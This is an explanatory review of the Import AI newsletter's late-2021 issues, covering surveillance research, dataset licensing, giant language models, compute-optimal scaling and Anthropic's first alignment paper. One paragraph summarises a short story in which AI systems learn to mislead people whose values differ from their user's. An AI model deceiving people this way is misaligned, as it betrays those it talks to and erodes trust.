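# Import AI, October to December 2021: Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and Anthropic's first paper

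## What was Import AI in late 2021, and what did it cover that quarter?

Import AI is a usually weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy, written by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist. By his account, he was the world's only reporter on distributed systems (software that runs across many machines) at The Register, a technology news site, and then the world's only neural-network reporter at Bloomberg. He left for OpenAI in 2016 and stayed more than four years, first in strategy and communications and later as policy director. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems and studies how to make them safe. A former editor at Bloomberg recalled in Entrepreneur trying to talk Clark out of joining OpenAI, and wrote that whenever the editor asked how to learn about AI, Clark said to just read the research papers.

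In the newsletter, Clark more or less follows that advice on other people's behalf. On the *About* page of his website, he writes that the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people. He believes that closing such gaps in knowledge will help societies stay stable while the technology changes them. The statement is undated, and he may have phrased it differently in 2021, but that year's issues fit it.

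Most items open with a headline and a joke between ellipses, followed by a few paragraphs on what the researchers did and how well it worked. Clark then usually gives his opinion under the label "Why this matters", and the item ends with links to the paper and any code. He was still using the label in *Import AI 482*, in an item about Huawei's chips (Clark, 2026).

In October 2021, Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote a guest section on AI ethics, which Clark edited and billed as an experiment. It ran in four issues and did not appear again that quarter. Gupta's first piece, in Clark's *Import AI 268* (2021), covered a University of Southampton study of ways to audit AI systems and assess their effects. The researchers reviewed 169 publications and found only 39 with tools that anybody could use in practice, a proportion Gupta called shocking.

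Every issue closes with Tech Tales, a very short science fiction story by Clark. "The Most Ethical System", from *Import AI 270*, takes up that month's argument about whose values an AI system should have. It is written as a page from a history book of the year 2120. In the mid-2020s, AI companies tire of criticism over the values of their products and adopt "Ethical Fine-Tuning", a technique that lets each user set a system's morality in a few turns of conversation. The systems then learn to avoid quarrels by misleading anyone whose values differ from their own user's. People are happy for a time, but no shared ethics survives, and an international accord eventually bans the technique. Clark named as one inspiration the controversy over Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that passed moral judgement on situations people typed in.

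### Language models and GPT-3

A few terms come up in nearly every issue. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. By adding each prediction to the text and predicting again, it can write paragraphs, answer questions or translate. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to improve the predictions, and in 2021 people usually stated a model's size as its number of parameters. The training text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

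GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in 2020. It was novel more for how people could use it than for any single score. Previously, people retrained a model for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could put a few worked examples in the prompt (the opening text given to the model) and the model would continue the pattern. At the end of 2021, it was still unclear how much the examples helped. In *Import AI 273*, Clark picked this question from a long survey of the field as one that researchers should work on.

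By late 2021, other companies were building models using the same approach as GPT-3 and comparing them with it. Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, called GPT-3 "the reference model for all of this stuff".

### What the eleven issues contained

The issues of the quarter run from 268 to 278, all sent on Mondays. Numbers 268 to 271 came out on 4, 11, 18 and 25 October, 272 to 275 on 1, 8, 15 and 22 November, and 276 to 278 on 6, 13 and 27 December. Clark skipped 29 November and 20 December. Leaving out the stories, the eleven issues hold 59 items:

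| Subject | Items | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 12 | 269, 270 (two), 271, 272, 273, 274, 275, 277 (three), 278 |
| Images and video, apart from faces and surveillance | 11 | 268, 269 (two), 271, 272, 273, 274 (three), 276, 278 |
| Policy, ethics and public understanding | 10 | 268 (two), 269 (two), 270, 271, 275 (two), 277, 278 |
| Surveillance and faces | 7 | 269, 270, 271 (two), 273, 274, 276 |
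| AI safety and general intelligence | 5 | 269, 272 (two), 277, 278 |
| Problems with datasets | 3 | 268 (two), 273 |
| Computer security | 3 | 268, 271, 276 |
| Robotics and reinforcement learning | 3 | 270, 271, 272 |
| Chips, supercomputers and automated network design | 3 | 275, 276, 278 |
| Mathematics and finance | 2 | 272, 277 |

Only four of the 59 items (about 7%) cover a new language model with more parameters than GPT-3: Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, Inspur's Yuan 1.0, Google's GLaM and DeepMind's Gopher. The count slightly understates their prominence, because three of the four appeared in an issue title.

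Much of the rest of the coverage was modest and practical. In *Import AI 269*, Clark (2021) described a set of photographs for teaching computers to spot debris on airport runways. He covered a benchmark for the Catalan language in December, and in *Import AI 278* he pointed journalists to free stock pictures that depict AI more accurately than the usual images of glowing brains.

Some items could sit in a different row. StyleGAN3, NVIDIA's generator of realistic pictures, is counted under images, though fake portraits are among its obvious uses. The two large middle groups, images and policy, each cover varied topics. Clark returned to surveillance more consistently than to any other subject except language.

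### Surveillance

Clark remarked in passing in *Import AI 272* that he spent a lot of time writing about surveillance. The technology that worried him most was person re-identification, in which software takes a picture of someone from one camera and tries to find the same person in another camera's footage, without needing to know who they are. In *Import AI 271*, Clark called this one of the scarier applications of AI because it makes cheap tracking possible with the CCTV cameras that cities already have. He was discussing a survey by researchers at Sichuan University, which described rapid progress but also several limitations. The methods relied on labelled images, which are expensive to collect, and coped poorly with large changes in image quality. Most systems also used separate software to find people and to match them.

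Two weeks later, Clark reported on a study that gave reason to be careful about that progress. Researchers at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China took five standard re-identification datasets and corrupted the images in about twenty ways, including rain, snow, frost, blur and changes of brightness. Good performance on the clean images did not generally predict good performance on the corrupted ones, so a record score on a clean benchmark is weak evidence that street cameras have become better at following people in bad weather. Clark wanted to know how "real" the improvements were, and this was about the best evidence he had that quarter. He also credited the researchers for admitting that much of the field's data comes from people who never consented, which he seldom saw in surveillance papers.

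The most concrete case was a plan for political surveillance in Henan, a province in central China, which Clark (2021) covered in *Import AI 276*, drawing on a Reuters report. A tender document of 29 July, which shows only what officials wanted to buy, described a system that would compile files on journalists and foreign students, using 3,000 face-recognition cameras linked to national and regional databases. Reuters did not mention re-identification, but Clark guessed that the system would use it too, and said he would put "a sizeable bet" on this. The authorities could then follow a reporter through a city, so the people the reporter met would lose their anonymity and others would be too frightened to talk. Even without re-identification, the cameras could expose many sources.

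In *Import AI 274*, Clark called BiosecurID a surveillance dataset, which stretches the term rather far. A group of Spanish researchers had collected faces in two and three dimensions, fingerprints, hands, iris scans, handwriting, signatures, typing patterns and speech from about 400 people, in four sessions over four months. The researchers called it a biometric database, and the participants came to an office four times to give samples, unlike pedestrians filmed by a camera. Clark suggested that software that learns from several kinds of signal at once could one day combine such traits to analyse and predict how people behave. BiosecurID itself offers little evidence for that forecast, which was about other systems.

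Two of the items about faces dealt with bias. Surveillance software often has to enlarge a blurry face before it can use it, and if the enlarging program was trained on few faces of some race, it may make a person of that race look like a member of another. Clark described a dataset of 1.7 million celebrity photographs that researchers had assembled to reduce this problem, and observed that it served both ethicists and the surveillance industry.

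The other was a comparison of humans and machines at recognising faces. Clark's headline said that computers have the same biases as people and are more accurate, but by his own summary the "same biases" part applies mostly to the academic models. Humans and those models both did better with men and with light-skinned faces. The commercial services, which are what police forces or companies would buy, were so accurate that the researchers could not measure any major disparities between groups, although Microsoft's did somewhat worse than the others and tended to do better with men.

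### Where the data comes from

All these systems need large amounts of pictures or text, and Clark looked at how researchers get them in three items. His main example was ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs from the internet that had been the standard training set for computer vision for about a decade. Its makers had gathered pictures of people without asking, attached strange labels to some of them, and paid little attention to copyright.

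One answer Clark described was PASS, a set of 1.4 million images without people, from Oxford University. The researchers started with 100 million pictures from Flickr and kept those whose licence allowed free reuse with credit. They used face-detecting software to remove pictures with people in them, and human checkers then removed what it had missed, along with number plates, signatures and other personal details. Models first trained on PASS later performed about as well as models first trained on ImageNet, and sometimes better. If that holds generally, much computer vision work could have been done without photographs of strangers. However, PASS has no labels, so it can replace ImageNet only where a model learns from unlabelled pictures.

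In the same issue, Clark discussed a critical history of ImageNet by researchers at Google and the Center for Applied Data Ethics. They argued that the demand for data produces datasets that contain bad material, and that debates about fairness or accountability keep getting reduced to whether there is enough data. Clark granted that datasets had become too large for any person to look through, but he was "a bit grumpy" with critics who write as if there were a ready way to build systems that need much less data.

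He had a point about the engineering, and nobody has since found an easy way round it. But he didn't address the historians' complaint that every ethical question gets turned into one about quantities of data, because his reply was also about quantities of data. Some of the problems could be fixed without any such breakthrough. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) note in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that the original version's categories for people have since been revised.

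A week after the grumpy remark, Clark reported that Microsoft had trained face-analysis software on computer-generated faces alone, and that it worked on photographs of real people. He concluded that data was sometimes just "'compute' in a trenchcoat", meaning that a company with enough computers can manufacture it. Using generated faces removes the problem of consent for the training pictures, and gives an advantage to whoever owns the most computers.

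The licensing item was the most useful of the three for businesses. Researchers at Huawei and two Canadian universities asked whether a company may lawfully build a commercial product on a public dataset, and devised a procedure for checking. Engineers first trace the dataset to its sources and collect the licence at each level. For instance, CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures, is a selection from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, which took its pictures from other sources. Lawyers then check all the licences against the planned product, and the company either goes ahead or records the conflict.

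The researchers tried this on six widely used datasets, including ImageNet. According to Clark, using five of the six in commercial AI could breach a licence. The exception was MS COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes. Clark thought that fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, probably covered much of the scraped data, which would reduce the risk, but he cited no ruling. Huawei's own product teams objected that the procedure took too much manual work, and they wanted software to do it.

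### Writing about competitors

At the time, Clark worked for Anthropic, which was in the same business as several of the laboratories he reviewed. Anthropic had nothing on sale yet, and it dates its first commercial model to two years after its start. But it was already researching language models, as were Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, which had far more money.

Clark disclosed his connection to Anthropic once in the eleven issues. Near the end of *Import AI 277*, he put a note in brackets, "as a reminder", that his day job was at Anthropic, and announced the company's first paper. The word "reminder" suggests that he had told readers before. The announcement takes two sentences and has no "Why this matters" section. In the same issue he gave Gopher, a rival's model, several paragraphs, most of them friendly, and quoted DeepMind at length on safety, so he doesn't seem to have been using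 the newsletter to promote his employer.

The other ten issues do not name Anthropic, though in a few places a new reader would have wanted to know about Clark's connection to it. In October Clark praised NVIDIA for naming the harms its image generator could cause, and contrasted it with companies "(e.g, Google)" that bury such statements. In November he disagreed with an essay from the start-up Hugging Face against ever-larger language models, arguing that big models probably had scientific, strategic and economic uses that small ones could not match. Anthropic's plans depended on something like this being true. He also found it "somewhat odd" that Microsoft had announced its giant model without mentioning OpenAI or GPT-3, but did not disclose that he had worked on policy at OpenAI and co-written the GPT-3 paper.

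Clark worked in the technology industry, but at least once he agreed with one of its critics. In *Import AI 275*, he summarised an essay by Meredith Whittaker, who had just become an adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, on how companies had captured AI research. He said her critique was correct, and complained only that she had not explained how anybody could build up enough power to counter the companies.

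Clark's position has become harder to describe briefly now that he leads the Anthropic Institute, the company's centre for studying the effects of AI on society, while still writing the newsletter. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) told readers that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps make it happen, and that he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

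## What did the giant language models of that quarter show?

Four of the quarter's models had more parameters than GPT-3. The three from DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with NVIDIA outperformed GPT-3 on most of the tests they had in common with it, while the fourth, from Inspur, worked mainly in Chinese. Within a few months, DeepMind showed that the companies were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, although size had looked like the obvious reason for the progress.

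### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October but did not release it. The model has 530 billion parameters and was the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) that anyone had disclosed.

Much of the achievement was engineering. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* that training takes about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to store each parameter, the latest adjustment to it and some running averages. For 530 billion parameters, that comes to more than 10 terabytes. The NVIDIA A100 chips they used hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing these values alone would fill over 130 chips.

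The engineers split the model both by layer and within each layer. It has 105 layers, which process the text one after another, and they put three layers on each of 35 servers. Inside a server, they divided every layer among eight chips. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need the fast links inside a server. Much less data has to travel between servers, so a slower network is enough there. One copy of the model therefore takes 8 × 35 = 280 chips. To speed up training, the engineers ran several copies side by side on different text and combined their adjustments after each batch.

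Clark reported that Microsoft used 4,480 chips, enough to hold 16 copies of the model. That is the total number of chips in NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, and the actual run may have used fewer. Smith and colleagues published speeds for 2,240 to 3,360 chips, or 8 to 12 copies. At the fastest of these speeds, training on 270 billion tokens would take about five weeks.

Adding copies also wastes more of each chip's time. The last of the 35 servers is idle until the first piece of text reaches it, and the first server is idle at the end of the batch. If a copy gets *m* pieces of text per batch, its servers are busy for *m* / (*m* + 34) of the time. With the team's batches of 1,920 pieces, handled one by one, the servers are busy 88% of the time with 8 copies and 78% with 16.

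Megatron-Turing NLG did only a little better than GPT-3 on most tests. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it correctly predicted the last word of a story passage 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for GPT-3, and picked the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.3% for GPT-3. On reading questions from high-school English exams, it scored 47.9% to GPT-3's 46.8%, but a group of far smaller models trained specifically for those exams had already reached 91.4%. One of the larger gains was on yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, where it scored 84.8% and GPT-3 scored 77.5%.

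On a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial word patterns, Megatron-Turing scored 52% without examples in the prompt, barely better than guessing, and 73% with them. GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, stayed near 50% either way. A model may need to be fairly large before examples help much.

Clark found it remarkable that a multinational didn't seem to have a better training dataset than The Pile, a free collection of text from the volunteer group EleutherAI. He was mostly right, since 11 of the 15 datasets in the mix came from The Pile and supplied about 61% of the training text. Another 29% came from two new snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 10% from two existing collections, RealNews and CC-Stories.

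Microsoft went beyond The Pile, but only to other text scraped from the web, and it filtered the new pages much as EleutherAI had. This supports Clark's broader point that even the largest companies were relying on such text. Microsoft may still have had better data that it couldn't or wouldn't use for training.

### Gopher

In December, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested it on 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models*. Earlier language models had results on 124 of these tasks, and Gopher beat the best earlier result on 100 of them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60%, against 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected a score like that between June 2022 and June 2023.

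The largest gain was on the high-school reading questions, where Gopher scored 71.6% and Megatron-Turing 47.9%, but the comparison is poor because DeepMind laid out the questions differently in the prompt. In a later DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) warn against comparing the two scores.

DeepMind's own smaller models are a better comparison. The team trained five, from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same dataset and for the same 300 billion tokens as Gopher, so any difference in results should come from size and the extra compute that goes with it. Gopher improved on the best smaller model by more than 25% on 79 tasks, improved by less than that on 57, and did no better on the remaining 16.

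Scale helped most with knowledge of medicine, science and the humanities, and with reading comprehension and fact-checking. On the high-school reading questions, the model with 7.1 billion parameters got 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those with too little information to judge. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models knew more facts but didn't understand misinformation more deeply. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text, and more likely to continue a toxic prompt with more toxic text.

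The gains were smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense. Gopher did worse than smaller models on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, and Rae and colleagues doubted that scale alone would bring a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. The smaller models were already fairly good at the common-sense tests, which left less room for improvement.

Clark thought some of Gopher's advantage over GPT-3 probably came from its dataset, MassiveText, which he described as about 2.3 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher on only 300 billion of them, or 12.8%. GPT-3 was also trained on 300 billion tokens, so the amount of text can't explain why Gopher was better.

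The quality of the training text might explain Gopher's performance. To check their filtering, Rae and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on successive versions of their web data. Removing junk pages helped a lot, and removing duplicates helped further. Models trained on the final version beat models trained on two standard web datasets. Books also made up 27% of Gopher's training text, compared with 16% of GPT-3's, and Gopher was especially good at predicting the text of books and articles.

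Rae and colleagues credited both scale and the dataset, which seems fair. It is impossible to tell from their results how much each contributed to Gopher's lead over GPT-3, because they did not train a model of GPT-3's size on MassiveText.

### Yuan 1.0 and GLaM

Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese company Inspur, has 245 billion parameters. Clark was most impressed by a test in which people judged whether a human or a model had written a text. He reported that they were right 49.57% of the time (49.16% in a version of the paper), against 52% for GPT-3. Since guessing gives 50%, he concluded that Yuan's text was indistinguishable from human writing, and called it "a big deal".

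Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, tested whether people could tell the model's writing from human writing, but they collected only 83 questionnaires about 24 generated texts. Fourteen of the 24 were couplets, poems or pieces of dialogue of only 10 to 20 tokens, which gives a reader little to judge. Most of the participants they interviewed had chosen whichever text they thought better as the human one, so the test partly measured taste. Wu and colleagues also admit that Yuan starts to repeat itself in articles of more than 1,000 characters. The test is decent evidence that Yuan could write good short passages in Chinese.

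Clark inferred from Inspur's Yuan and Huawei's PanGu, a model of about 200 billion parameters, that Chinese companies were peers of the leading Western laboratories, and that American policymakers should see China as a peer. Yuan supports his view on engineering, because Inspur kept 2,128 chips running at 45% of their theoretical maximum speed, about as good as the 36% to 40% that Microsoft and NVIDIA reported.

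But the parameter count makes Yuan look like a bigger project than it was. Inspur trained it on only 180 billion tokens. Wu and colleagues put its training compute at 4,095 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is one day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), more than GPT-3's 3,640. Their figure includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. Without those, it comes to about 3,070, 16% less than GPT-3. Inspur had shown that it could carry out a project like GPT-3 some 17 months after OpenAI. That made it a serious competitor, but it is weaker evidence about who would come up with the next idea.

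Google's GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters, but only about 97 billion of them, or 8%, are active for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Every other layer contains 64 sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network picks two of them for each token. So Clark was right to tell readers not to think of GLaM as about six times larger than GPT-3.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, found that their model beat GPT-3 on average across 29 tests, with about half the operations per token. Training took about a third of the energy. Most of that saving must have come from newer chips and better software, because Google trained GLaM on about 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3, which made the total number of operations roughly the same. Better evidence for the design itself is that after 280 billion tokens, and so about half of GPT-3's compute, GLaM already matched or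 beat GPT-3 on most of the averages.

As with Gopher, Clark partly credited the size of the dataset, 1.6 trillion tokens, though Google used well under half of it. Du and colleagues also had evidence that data quality mattered. They trained a smaller model twice, once with web pages drawn from 143 billion filtered tokens and once with pages drawn from about 7 trillion unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered pages did consistently better.

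### Simon's objection and Clark's reply

Julien Simon, "chief evangelist" at Hugging Face, a start-up that provides AI models and tools, thought companies should stop pursuing ever-larger models. In *Large Language Models*, published a few days after the Megatron-Turing announcement, he estimated that repeating the experiment would cost close to $100 million. Each server cost $199,000 and drew up to 6.5 kilowatts, and cooling would use at least as much power again. In return, benchmark results had improved relatively little. Models had been growing tenfold a year, and Simon expected this to lead to "diminishing returns, higher cost, more complexity, and new risks".

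He advised taking a small model that somebody else had trained and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on one's own data. He pointed to DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than the model BERT but keeps 97% of its language understanding, and to T0, which beat GPT-3 on many tasks at a sixteenth of the size.

The $100 million is misleading, because it is the price of a supercomputer that can do many other jobs once the five weeks of training are over. But Simon was right about the benchmarks. On the exam questions, for example, specialised models scored 91.4%. However, specialised models need somebody to collect training data for every new task, which GPT-3 could often do without.

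In his reply, Clark defended the uses of big models but conceded that the belief that bigger is better could be leading researchers to spend too much on them and not enough on refined, specialised ones. Neither man had evidence about whether spending the same money differently would have produced a better general model.

In December, Clark discussed an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, on whether language models understand anything. Clark compared the models to "extremely dumb brains in jars with really thick glass". They could surprise him, but then they would do something so stupid that he no longer saw them as the precursor to something very smart. He still thought it "pretty amazing" to have got that far by 2021.

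### Too large for their data

Training a dense model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as the token passes forward through the network, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³, operations.

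| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 | 180 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 |

The rule is approximate. DeepMind's fuller count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³, very close to Chinchilla's figure.

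DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test whether developers had the wrong balance between model size and amount of training text. The first four models in the table follow 2020 advice from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had studied how performance depends on size, data and compute. They concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

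Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and got a different answer. In one of their three methods, they fixed the compute and varied the size of the model, so that a larger model had to make do with less text. The errors formed a valley, with the best model somewhere in the middle. In another, they fitted a formula to the results:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

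Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training text. With a fixed amount of compute, reducing one of these terms raises the other, so the best choice minimizes their sum. All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times as large.

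Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because of how they scheduled training. A model trains best if the adjustments to its weights get smaller towards the end of a run, so the schedule should match the run's length. They had used one schedule for every run and taken results from the middle, which made short runs look worse than they were. Another cause was that most of their models were very small.

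The new analysis suggested that the compute used to train Gopher was best spent on a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, averaging 67.6% to Gopher's 60%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection of tests. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing on yes-or-no questions and on three of the four tests of common sense and story completion that Hoffmann and colleagues report for both. It had less than a seventh of Megatron-Turing's parameters and used about two-thirds of the compute.

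The experiment was not perfectly controlled. DeepMind changed the training algorithm a little, as well as the tokens and the mix of text, and cost limited it to two runs at this scale. Using four times as much training text also made it more likely that some test material was included. But these problems are small compared with a fourfold cut in model size, and the smaller experiments had predicted the result.

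By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, and one of about Megatron-Turing's size on 11 trillion, about 40 times as many as Megatron-Turing was. In Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, the companies had presented the small number of tokens as a strength and as evidence that larger models learn faster.

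Simon was therefore right that the race for parameters was wasteful, but wrong, or at least premature, about diminishing returns, because the same compute could still produce a much better model. Chinchilla takes less compute to run than Gopher but took about as much to train, which he would not have liked. It was also a general model, so it is little evidence for the refined, specialised models both men had in mind as the alternative.

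### Size, data and compute since then

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is still a common default. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts designs, applies it to active parameters only. However, the ratio is only meant to get the best model from a fixed training budget. A company also pays every time somebody uses the model, and small models are cheaper to use, so it can make sense to train a small one for far longer.

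Developers now deliberately train models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,875 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B, more than 90 times that ratio. The figures in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) work out to about 290 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B and 890 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, although the paper mistakenly labels them as multiples of the recommended ratio. Its main argument is that long training is even more worthwhile when a model makes many attempts at the same question.

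Large case studies cited in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggest that mixture-of-experts models can match or outperform dense models while using the same active compute or less. Multiplying their total parameter count by six would greatly overstate their training compute per token, so researchers count the operations each token needs, as in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026).

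Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the total compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ operations, and it used at least 170 times Gopher's compute. Epoch AI expects around 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027.

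Parameter counts among the largest models, by contrast, have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold in the two years before, according to the analyst firm Omdia in BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). The 5% figure must rest partly on guesswork, since several leading companies keep the size of their models secret. If it is even roughly right, the growth in size that Simon complained about almost stopped soon after he wrote, while spending on compute kept rising.

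## What did the issues report on AI safety, and what did Anthropic's first paper find?

The quarter's shortest item on AI safety was the notice of Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Clark described it only as "focused on simple baselines and investigations", which was modest but accurate. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried the easiest methods first, partly to have something to compare better methods with.

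Most earlier work on alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want and intend) had been theoretical or had focused on specialised systems. Askell and colleagues thought this had been justified when there was no capable general system to study, but no longer was now that large language models existed.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The paper defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it lacks, and redirects people who have a bad plan, such as writing a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and doesn't overstate its own abilities. A harmless one avoids insults and discrimination, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when giving sensitive advice.

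These aims can conflict, most obviously when someone asks for help building a bomb. The definition also doesn't specify whose interests count, which Askell and colleagues left to whoever deploys the system.

For their main test, the researchers wrote about 200 short conversations, each ending in two possible replies, and decided which reply was better. Roughly fifty conversations covered each of the three qualities, and the rest covered other behaviour. A model passed an item if it favoured the better reply. Since a long reply nearly always has a lower probability than a short one, the researchers looked at how much the question raised the probability of each reply:

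score = log [ *P*(reply given the question) / *P*(reply) ]

Anthropic's researchers also tested the models' honesty with TruthfulQA, a public test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. For harmlessness, they had the models continue 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and ran the results through software that detects toxic text. They also paid contractors to chat with two models at once and pick the more helpful and honest reply, which gave about 6,000 comparisons.

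The models did best on the honesty questions, although they made things up in ordinary conversation. Askell and colleagues called this part of the test a major weakness. The questions mostly measured accuracy and a preference for humble wording, but whether a reply is honest depends on what the speaker knows.

### A prompt, and a model trained to act as if it were there

Anthropic trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens each. Training the largest took less than 40% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

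The first experiment put a prompt of about 4,600 words in front of each conversation. It contained 14 invented exchanges in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning. With the prompt, the models chose better replies on the main test, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones. They also improved on harmlessness, although the prompt never shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity tended to fall with model size when the prompt was used.

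People often worry that making a model safer makes it less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores, apparently because they could not interpret it properly, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On predicting the last word of a story passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt, but changing the layout of the passages affected the scores far more.

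A prompt this long takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process it every time. It also left free only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens that the models could take in at once. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems, but it has a different effect. It changes which texts are likely in general, according to the model, whereas a prompt supplies the text that comes just before the model's output. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that sequence gets better at counting, but it won't predict that a new text starts with 64.

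Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as a model with it. The quantity to minimise is

*L*(θ) = *D*_KL( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*) )

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is some other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the model in training. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. In practice, the team ran the largest model with the prompt over a mixture of ordinary training text and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. At each position, they stored the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained each model to reproduce those probabilities without seeing the prompt.

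This worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests. Contractors preferred the prompted models slightly, about 53% of the time.

The contractors also preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 200-million-parameter model 84% of the time, but to the 13-billion-parameter model only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally good. They attributed the narrow margin to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, some human judges were already struggling to tell good models apart when the better one was less than a third of GPT-3's size.

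### Imitating good answers or comparing them

The second experiment compared two ways of learning from examples. In imitation learning, a model trains on good answers and learns to produce similar ones. A preference model instead sees a good and a bad answer and gives each a score, *r*. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = log(1 + exp(*r*_bad − *r*_good))

If the good answer scores 2 and the bad one scores 1, exp(1 − 2) is 0.37 and the loss is log(1 + 0.37), or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and if they were equal, it would be 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, which can also be converted to a probability. With a gap of 1, the good answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, according to the model.

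Preference models did much better than imitation, and often gained more from size, on three tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees: judging summaries, choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and saying which of two situations is more pleasant. The two methods differed little on six tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. The gap on the first three tasks makes sense, because someone training a model to imitate must either use only the very best answers, which leaves few examples, or teach it to copy mediocre ones as well.

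The rule about right-or-wrong tasks is less certain than the one about tasks judged by degree. A recent OpenAI study of maths problems had found that models trained to check answers gained more from extra data than models trained to imitate answers. Askell and colleagues suggested that imitation was unusually hard to beat in their own coding test because their models had already been trained on so much Python. The preference models also sometimes picked worse code when they had more attempts to choose from.

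### Votes as training data

Human comparisons are expensive, so the third experiment looked for free ones. The team took 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and scored each answer by its votes:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it

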